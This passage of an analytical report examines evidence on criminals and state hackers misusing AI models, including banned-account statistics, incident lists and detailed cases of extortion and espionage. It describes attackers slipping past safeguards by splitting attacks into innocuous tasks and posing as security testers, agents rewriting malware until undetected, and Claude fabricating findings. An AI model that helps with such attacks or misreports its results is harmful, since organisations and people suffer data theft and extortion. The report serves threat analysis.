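so the account still gets attention. The score measures how worrying an account looks, and Guru and colleagues say that it doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers now use AI for more dangerous work, although they admit that better detection may explain part of it.

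The rise is hard to reconcile with their finding that the most common techniques and how often attackers used them hardly changed. Many accounts may have been close to the line between low and medium risk, so that a small change moved a lot of them across it. Or investigators may have become better at finding out how much damage a user had done, which would raise an account's score even if the user's behavior stayed the same.

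The changes in particular techniques were small. Between the two halves of the year, account discovery (finding out which accounts exist on a network) rose 8.9% and automated data theft rose 6.2%, while phishing fell 8.6% and developing capabilities fell 12%. These seem to be relative changes in the number of observations, since Guru and colleagues write "percentage points" when they mean points. If so, 100 observations of account discovery would become about 109, a difference that could easily be chance. Guru and colleagues don't give the underlying numbers, so the claim that attackers are using AI deeper inside networks is plausible but not well established.

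The accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. But part of the difference comes from how the score is defined, because it includes damage, and someone who is already moving through a victim's network can do a lot of damage.

Technical skill correlated surprisingly weakly with the rest of the score (0.28). According to Anthropic, the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini and colleagues (2026) at Talos, Cisco's security research group, came close to the opposite conclusion. They studied records of prompts that attackers had left on their own machines and found that beginners produced malicious programs that worked but did little, while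 experts got sophisticated and complex ones.

Both results can be true. Anthropic counted the techniques people tried, and a beginner with an agent can try as many as an expert. Biasini and colleagues looked at how good the resulting programs were.

### Why banned accounts aren't typical attackers

It would be a mistake to conclude that two thirds of criminals who use AI want malware. Suppose that 10,000 criminals use a model, 2,000 of them to write malware and the other 8,000 only for things like translating messages to victims. Requests for malware are conspicuous, so the company catches 20% of the first group. Translation looks like office work, so it catches only 2.5% of the second. It then bans

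2,000 × 20% = 400 people who wrote malware

8,000 × 2.5% = 200 people who didn't.

Two thirds of the banned accounts were used to write malware, although only a fifth of the criminals wrote it. Counts of banned accounts could also understate the share of criminals who write malware, for instance if malware authors are better at hiding their activity.

Choosing accounts with plenty of detail may add to the problem. Of the 832 accounts, 80% had used Claude Code, and a long programming session probably leaves more to classify than a few chat questions. Someone who only asked Claude to improve one phishing email is unlikely to be in the study.

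Anthropic's customers aren't typical either. Claude is popular with programmers, so criminals who want code may be more likely to choose it than criminals who want help with a romance scam.

### What Google and OpenAI report

Google can find AI use by attackers who have never used its Gemini models, because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims. According to CyberInsider, Google's September report draws on these investigations, the company's tracking of known groups, and activity that its defences detected.

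In that report, Google describes criminals and state-backed hackers moving from using AI as an assistant to using agents that scan targets, fix their own failures and collect passwords. One group seeking money built and launched a large password-theft operation in under six hours. SecurityWeek adds that a Chinese group was experimenting with AI tools to automate break-ins and the work that follows. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group again reported that attackers were increasingly moving beyond "basic prompting", this time to systems of several agents working together.

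OpenAI's recent reports are mostly about deception. The cases in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) include scams and four covert influence operations. In August, the company banned accounts that ran romance and investment fraud from Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used invented journalists and a think tank to spread political messages.

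Anthropic's study features mostly code and these OpenAI reports feature mostly help with lying, but neither shows what criminals want most, because each company selected its cases. Anthropic included only accounts that had broken its rules on cyber misuse, which leaves out most ordinary fraud. OpenAI chooses which cases to write about, and its October 2025 report also covered cyberattacks.

The two companies' totals aren't comparable either, because OpenAI counts networks, which can each include many accounts, while Anthropic's study counts individual accounts. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks in about 20 months. Anthropic's study covers 832 accounts in a year.

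Anthropic and Google agree that some attackers now let agents carry out parts of an attack, but Google makes this sound more common. Guru and colleagues found that attackers were much less likely to use Claude for live decisions inside a network than for preparation, while Google presents agents as the main development of the year. Timing may explain most of the difference, because Anthropic's data end in March 2026. Google may also be describing the most advanced groups it knows of, and a few striking cases from such groups would show that these attacks are possible but not that they are common.

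All three companies have something to gain from these reports. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a short companion piece to Google's November report, goes straight from describing the threat to presenting Google's own AI security product. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models that criminals misuse, so they want to look vigilant. They can also report only the misuse they found.

Despite these motives, the evidence that misuse happens is strong, because a company has little reason to invent criminals among its own customers. Claims about how fast misuse is growing are more doubtful, because they depend on how hard the company looked for it and are difficult for outsiders to check.

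### A public list of incidents

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of doing so. The list had 289 entries by 17 November 2026. Each entry is an operation that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has described.

Miessler grades the evidence in three levels:

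- Confirmed (146 incidents) means that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says attackers used AI, and has evidence such as recovered prompts.
- Strong (110) means that a credible firm or agency infers it from traces, such as comments in the code that look like a model's.
- Suspected (33) means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

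An incident can count as "confirmed" if an AI company reports it with evidence, even if no second party has checked. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed incidents lack a second independent source.

| Year | Incidents | AI carried out attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
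| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The number of incidents more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, with six weeks of the year still to go. But the list counts published reports, and Miessler says so plainly. The total depends on the number of attacks and also on how often somebody notices the AI and writes about it. If there were 1,000 such attacks in 2025 and 8% reached the list, that would give the 80 in the table. If attacks then rose by 30% and the share that reached the list rose to 13.6%, the result would be

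1,300 × 13.6% = 177.

The count would have more than doubled while attacks rose by less than a third.

Reporting clearly affected the earlier figures. OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024, and the list has five incidents from that month, all involving ChatGPT. Three more ChatGPT incidents date from October 2024, when OpenAI published another report. These eight incidents make up nearly a third of the year's 27, though criminals probably didn't use ChatGPT more in those two months than in others.

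The kinds of incident on the list have also changed. All five from 2023 involve faked voices or faces, which can be made without a language model. Anyone using the list to count misuse of language models would have to remove such cases first.

The growing share of attacks in which AI did some of the work itself is better evidence of a real change. If people had just reported more of everything, the total would have grown but the share would have stayed about the same. The rise from none of 27 to 79 of 177 (45%) is much too large to be chance, and it fits what Anthropic and Google describe. Still, an attack by an agent is more newsworthy than a phishing email polished with ChatGPT, so the 45% is probably too high for attacks in general. AI only assisted a person in 197 of the 289 incidents on the list.

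Miessler admits that the list omits some incidents and contains errors about others. It must omit a great many, because Anthropic alone banned nearly three times as many accounts in a single year as the list has incidents since 2023. An account isn't the same thing as an attack, but the gap gives some idea of how much misuse is never reported publicly.

Counts of what criminals discuss are much larger. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts over 22 million illicit posts in the first half of 2026 that discussed or advertised AI for crime. Many of these are presumably advertisements, repeated posts or idle talk, so the count is evidence of interest rather than of attacks.

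Even tools that anyone can download often have no known criminal use. Miessler also tracks 154 freely available systems for running attacks with AI agents and has found reports of attackers using 14 of them. Attackers may not have used the other 140, or may have used them without anyone finding out.

### Which models criminals choose

The list is little help in ranking models, because reports name the model in only 119 of the 289 incidents. AI companies also tend to report on their own models, so if a company investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings, criminals will appear to use its models more than those of a company that does neither.

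In June, the security company ReliaQuest published *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a review of what criminals say on underground forums. It finds that few criminals try to build their own AI for hacking, which is expensive and unreliable, and that most look for ways to misuse existing models.

According to ReliaQuest, criminals seem to be developing a lasting preference for open models without safeguards, such as versions of Qwen and Mistral. They consider these less capable than the best commercial models but more predictable, and they can run them privately without worrying that a company will end the session. They still want commercial models for high-quality results and deep research, and some advertise access to accounts meant for verified defenders. ReliaQuest couldn't fully verify these offers.

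ReliaQuest's press release is more definite than the report, saying that criminal preference "has shifted" to open models and that defenders "remain a step ahead". ReliaQuest sells AI-based defence, and the report's more careful wording fits its evidence better.

Check Point's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) also found forum users of every skill level trying open models on their own computers, to avoid moderation and bans and to keep their work private. But in Axios's *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), a researcher said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take considerable expertise and computing power.

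Commercial models also get the most mentions on forums. The QLDR's *How AI is helping criminals target more victims online* reports that ChatGPT was by far the most discussed AI tool on hacking forums, followed by Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Claude. According to Transmit Security, the security company CrowdStrike found 550% more mentions of ChatGPT than of any other model, or 6.5 times as many. However, ChatGPT is also the best-known chatbot among people who aren't criminals, and even a complaint that it refuses requests counts as a mention.

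Attackers' prompts are better evidence than their forum posts. Biasini and colleagues collected prompts from commercial services, including Claude Code and Gemini. Attackers used these services to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and search for flaws. The safeguards gave little protection, which contradicts the forum users who called ChatGPT unusable.

But the researchers searched for records left by applications that use online models, so they were bound to find people who used online models. Their sample also includes only attackers careless enough to leave those records where a security company could get them. The sample shows that many criminals still use commercial models successfully, but it doesn't show what share of criminals do.

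The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* says that, according to Google, the price of stolen AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled in 2026. This also suggests that criminals find these accounts more useful than free models, since they probably wouldn't pay more for them otherwise. A shortage of stolen accounts could also explain the rise, and prices in this market are a rough guide at best. Rapid7 (2026) describes the market as volatile and full of hype, with some sellers repackaging public models at inflated prices.

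Criminals probably use both, much as other people do, and choose whichever causes them the least trouble for the task. ReliaQuest argues that safeguards are worthwhile even when they fail to stop an attacker, because they push criminals towards weaker models. This is true, but the benefit shrinks as open models improve. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash more than doubled participants' average score.

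A commentary in Lawfare argues that routine hacking no longer requires the best models. Its example is an attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and could now automate just as much with an open model on a local machine. If many attackers make that switch, companies will ban fewer of them, and counts of misuse will fall even without a drop in attacks.

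## Reported attacks examined one by one

Counts of banned accounts and published incidents give some idea of how often attackers use AI, but detailed reports on single attacks show much more about what a model contributed. Many of the best-known reports come from Anthropic, which had records to study because the attackers were using Claude.

Those records are much weaker evidence of what happened to the victims. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, are the most notable and novel ones the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company says they "aren't typical misuse".

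### Data extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and then threatened to publish it unless they paid. The targets included healthcare providers, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions. Unlike a ransomware gang, the criminal didn't lock anyone's files, so the victims' only reason to pay was fear of exposure.

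Claude wrote and disguised malware, and produced new versions when antivirus software still detected the old ones. It also scanned thousands of possible entry points and helped during live break-ins.

The rest of Claude's work was analysis and writing. It sorted the stolen records by potential value and read the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. It drafted ransom notes that cited each victim's finances and staff numbers and gave a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. It also wrote "profit plans" that set out the alternatives, such as selling the data or blackmailing the individuals in it. A refusal test that contained only requests for malware would not have covered any of these tasks.

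The number of victims is less certain than most accounts suggest. Anthropic wrote that the operation was "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations, while The Japan Times (2025) reported that it had "impacted" at least 17. Anthropic describes data taken from a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers, so some break-ins succeeded, but it doesn't say how many or whether anyone paid. In one place it says the demands were $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

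Anthropic has also described the criminal's part in two ways. In a Verge interview quoted by OODAloop, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) said that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations" in this case, unlike in the new one. Both descriptions can be true if a person gave the orders and Claude carried out every step. But each made the latest case at the time look like the bigger advance, which is a reason to be careful with both.

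Outsiders can't settle the question from the published material. The ransom note and attack summaries in the August report are simulations, and Anthropic labels them that way. The company banned the accounts and gave technical details to selected partners.

### Espionage against about thirty organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

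The hackers built a system that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to many copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, which is a clear example of the dual-use problem. Many of the tasks looked legitimate on their own, so a model that judged each request separately had little evidence of an attack.

The hackers used little new malware and relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools. Claude wrote code mainly to exploit the flaws it had found. It also mapped networks, tested stolen passwords, searched databases, judged which data had intelligence value and wrote up the results so that another operator could take over.

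Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. Requests peaked at several per second, which is faster than a person can type, so a program must have been sending them. The rate doesn't show how many of the requests achieved anything.

The percentage also depends on what one counts. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore did only about 3% to 5% of the work in these examples, measured by time. But they chose the targets, and they approved each move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of what to take. In a shorter account, Anthropic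 says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The human share of the important decisions would be far higher than 20%.

The estimate covers tactical work, so it presumably leaves out building the system. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the "hardest part" and "human intensive", according to a commentary in Lawfare. He also suggested that one person using the finished system could do the work of a team of about ten. That would be a large uplift, but the figure is an investigator's estimate, not a measurement.

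Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a major discovery. The hackers had to spend time checking its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The models people use for attacks today are much better than those of September 2025, so this obstacle is probably smaller now.

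Many security professionals doubted the report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. One consultant quoted in The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, adds that AI's role was unclear and that the hackers succeeded against only a few targets, perhaps because Claude kept inventing results.

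The complaint about missing traces is strong, because without them outsiders could not confirm the attack or the Chinese link. The low success rate is harder to interpret. If "a handful" means five, the attack succeeded against about one in six of its thirty targets, but large companies and governments are difficult targets, and nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same ones.

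Some critics also thought the reliance on free tools made the attack unimpressive. The commentary in Lawfare replies that free tools are to be expected, and this seems right. Spies have little reason to build something new when an existing tool works, and public tools also reveal less about their users. Anthropic and its critics were closer on the need for people than the headlines suggested. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that the company and outside experts both said effective attacks of this kind still take skilled humans.

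The House Committee on Homeland Security took the report seriously enough to ask Anthropic to testify. Its *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "partially autonomous", which is a fair description. The committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) lists the company's Logan Graham as a witness at the hearing that December. Testimony lets legislators question the company about its account, but it doesn't replace an independent investigation.

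Anthropic's September 2026 report lists technical indicators for several other cases, which answers the critics' main complaint about those cases but not about this one.

### Russian-linked espionage

One of the September cases is an espionage operation against government, military, diplomatic and defence organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with" public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with the Russian state. One operator spoke Russian, and the methods and targets also fit this attribution. Anthropic's wording is cautious, and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) also presents the claims as allegations.

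Much of the operation concerned Ukraine and military drones. The hackers copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. They also stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design, its suppliers and the details of a product the company hadn't announced. Some of the theft went well beyond the war. The hackers took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

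Anthropic counts more than 20 targeted organisations, including some that appeared only in the hackers' plans or that they only scouted. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that the campaign "hit" more than 20, which goes further than the evidence. Anthropic's figure may also be too low as a count of targets, because it says elsewhere that the hackers scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone. The best guide to how many organisations lost data is a partial count of at least eight, whose email was taken in one part of the operation.

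Claude helped at every stage. It wrote and maintained malware and phishing websites, researched targets, ran commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some jobs, such as renewing stolen access, ran unattended on a schedule. People made each targeting decision and otherwise stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for the automated work.

Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published a report in July on one of the hackers' methods, which infected hotel guests' devices through the hotel's Wi-Fi. Microsoft's report is separate evidence that someone was using the method, but the evidence of Claude's role comes from Anthropic.

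### Whether automatic revision shifts costs to defenders

The hackers also had AI agents check whether security products could detect their malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until no product detected it. The extortionist of 2025 had similarly asked Claude for new versions, but these agents made them without waiting for a request.

Security products recognise malware partly by its signature, a pattern in the program's code that matches a known sample. When a security company finds a new malicious program, it can send the signature to all its customers, which makes the program nearly useless. A few hours of a defender's work can therefore force the attackers to spend weeks building another.

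A simple model shows how automation could reverse this. Let *D* be the time before security products detect a new version, and *R* the time the attackers need to replace it. The share of the time in which the attackers have an undetected version is then

*D* / (*D* + *R*).

Suppose that detection takes three days and that a human programmer needs 20 days to build a replacement. The attackers have working malware for 3 / 23, or 13%, of the time. If agents can build the replacement in an hour, the share rises to 72 / 73, or about 99%. The defenders now have to find and analyse a new version every three days, while the attackers pay for an hour of computing. (All of these times are invented.)

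The result depends just as much on *D*. Many security products also monitor what a program does, and a program that steals passwords still has to read them and send them somewhere, however often an agent rewrites its code. If products caught each new version within an hour, the attackers' share would fall from 99% to 50%. If they caught it before it could do anything, rewriting it would not help the attackers. Defenders can also use models to analyse new versions, which would reduce their costs.

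Some evidence suggests that watching behaviour works. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 turned up on customers' computers. Seven of these were versions of one ransomware program, all built within six days. Unit 42 attributes that pace to help from a language model, but existing methods still detected all 12 samples.

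That is encouraging but limited evidence. Unit 42 could only look for samples that somebody had already identified, so the study would miss any malware that evaded everyone. Palo Alto Networks also sells the products that detected the malware. Its records from customers' computers end in June 2025, before the Russian-linked operation that Anthropic describes, so they can't show how well the same products would work against agents that test each version before using it.

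Anthropic states without qualification that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders". It then says that capable attackers can now get past traditional detection faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory". The second claim is better supported. Anthropic saw the hackers use Claude to find, change and redeploy detected malware. But it doesn't give the figures needed to test the first claim: how long each version lasted, how quickly the agents replaced it, and how often a new version got past the defences on a victim's computer.

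### Extortion with exposed credentials

Anthropic's September report also covers several criminals the company suspects are affiliated with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They each seem to have used their own tools and methods, and the two best-known figures in the case refer to the activities of different people.

A French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. The shopkeeper's login page had the same flaw, CWE-798. The passwords and keys found in the apps, together with keys stolen from programmers' accounts, gave the affiliate its initial access in most of the break-ins that Anthropic could confirm.

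Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let their holder into an account without a password, from more than 40 companies. Anthropic says that AI agents did nearly all the work. In the same case, a break-in at a different provider gave access to data from thousands of its customers.

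The 1.8 million apps are poor evidence of what AI contributed, because ordinary software is good at downloading files and searching them for keys, and the affiliate used an existing scanner for the search. Claude may have helped to build or run the system around the scanner, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of that work Claude did.

The model probably mattered more once the criminals were inside. They often gave it a general goal, such as finding customer data, and let it study the system, write and run scripts, and try again until it succeeded. According to Anthropic, many of the criminals didn't understand the systems they had entered. One went from a single stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An expert might have been able to do that too, but these criminals apparently didn't need an expert's help.

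People still chose the targets and handled the extortion and the sale of data. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting flaws, while extorting the same companies. The criminals are the only source for this and for the claim that they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Criminals who want a ransom have a reason to exaggerate, so these claims deserve less trust than Anthropic's own observations of the data thefts.

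The affiliates also stole their victims' access keys for AI services. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. This complicates counts of misuse such as the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, because the owner of an account used in an attack may be another victim. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems and that the criminals never got into its own.

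### Malware that queries a model

In all of these cases, the attackers used a model from their own computers. Since 2025, researchers have also found malware that runs on the victim's device and sends requests to a language model from there.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malicious programs with new AI features. One contained text meant to mislead AI security tools but didn't query a model. Of the four that queried a model, two were experimental and two had appeared in real operations.

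One experimental program sent its own code to Google's Gemini for rewriting into a version that antivirus software wouldn't recognise. A variant did this every hour. This would have built the Russian-linked group's cycle of rewriting into the malware itself, but the author had switched off the self-updating function, and the program couldn't yet break into anything. The other experiment, which Google describes as a proof of concept, was ransomware that had a model write its attack scripts as it ran.

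APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, attacked Ukraine with malware that queried a language model. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified the malware in June 2025 and calls it the first it had seen do this in a live operation. Ukraine's computer emergency response team also reported it. The program posed as an image generator while it obtained commands from a Qwen model, ran them without any check, and sent documents and system details to the hackers.

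The program's requests to the model were fixed in advance, so APT28 could have written the commands itself and put them in the program. Using the model probably helped mainly by hiding the commands, because a scanner that searched the program's file for suspicious commands wouldn't find them.

The other program seen in real operations stole programmers' access keys and then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. A fixed list of commands does this kind of search badly, since secrets can be in any file and in any form.

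In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a program that gets part of its code from Gemini and runs that code without saving it to disk. It was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group. Its request to Gemini would look harmless to anyone who didn't know where it came from, so a model can't be expected to refuse it reliably. In the same report, Google said it hadn't yet seen state-backed groups gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI.

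In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described Android malware, first found by the security company ESET, that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen. Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. The operators supply the goal separately, so they can probably use the same program for many purposes. This is a more serious use of a model than APT28's, because screens differ from phone to phone and a fixed script would often tap the wrong place. Google found no infected apps in its store and did not say how many victims there were.

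These programs lose the abilities a model gives them when they can't reach one, and few could carry a model with them. The Qwen model that APT28 used has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, far too much to install on a victim's computer unnoticed. The malware therefore has to contact a provider, which can see the requests and cut off access. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the programs that used Gemini. APT28 probably relied on stolen access tokens, which stop working once the owner or the provider cancels them.

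Attackers can reduce this dependence. The operators of the Android malware can replace its access keys and servers remotely, so cancelling one key may only interrupt it. Others could use the victim's own AI tools, or run an open model on a server they control, where no provider could cut them off. But that server costs money, and defenders can block connections to it once they know its address.

Malware that queries a model while running seems to have been rare in 2025. None of the 12 samples that Unit 42 found on customers' computers did this, as far as its descriptions show. They contained AI-written code or used AI products as a lure. However, Unit 42's records end in the month Google identified APT28's program, so they can't show how common such malware has become since.

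### Fable and Mythos

Every cyberattack in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no cyber misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models. It reports only one misuse of them, a case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission).

This is some evidence that the filters and limits on access worked, because attackers did want Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days while trying to reach a Claude model before its release. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

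Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected, so someone may have misused Fable or Mythos without its knowledge. Attackers also had less time to misuse these models, because the first of them came out partway through the period.

It also does not make the attacks that did happen less serious. The hackers and criminals in the September report stole identity records, mailboxes and the data of thousands of companies. The models they used score well below Mythos on tests of attack ability. Keeping the strongest models from attackers would therefore not have prevented these attacks, though it may well prevent worse ones.

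### The cases compared

The last column of the table rates the public evidence, mainly by how much of it people outside the reporting company could check.

| Case | Code work by the model | Other work by the model | What people did | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Wrote and disguised malware | Sorted stolen data, set ransom sums, drafted demands | Gave the orders, though Anthropic's accounts differ on how closely | Moderate for Claude's role, weak for the number of victims and payments |
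| Espionage against about thirty organisations, 2025 | Wrote code to exploit flaws, with little new malware | Mapped networks, tested passwords, judged the value of data | Built the system, chose targets, approved key steps | Moderate for Claude's role, weak for the 80% to 90% and the Chinese link, with no technical traces published |
| Russian-linked espionage, 2026 | Wrote malware and revised it after detection | Researched targets, ran commands, organised stolen data | Chose each target, refined the instructions | Fairly strong for the operation, weak for the shift in costs |
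| Extortion affiliates, 2026 | Wrote scripts during break-ins | Explored unfamiliar systems, found and extracted data | Set goals, extorted victims, sold data | Fairly strong for the thefts, weak for AI's share in the app search |
| Malware that queries a model, 2025–2026 | Supplied commands or code while the malware ran | Chose where to tap on a phone, looked for secrets | Wrote the malware, set its goals, collected the data | Strong that it exists and that APT28 used it, weak for how much it adds |
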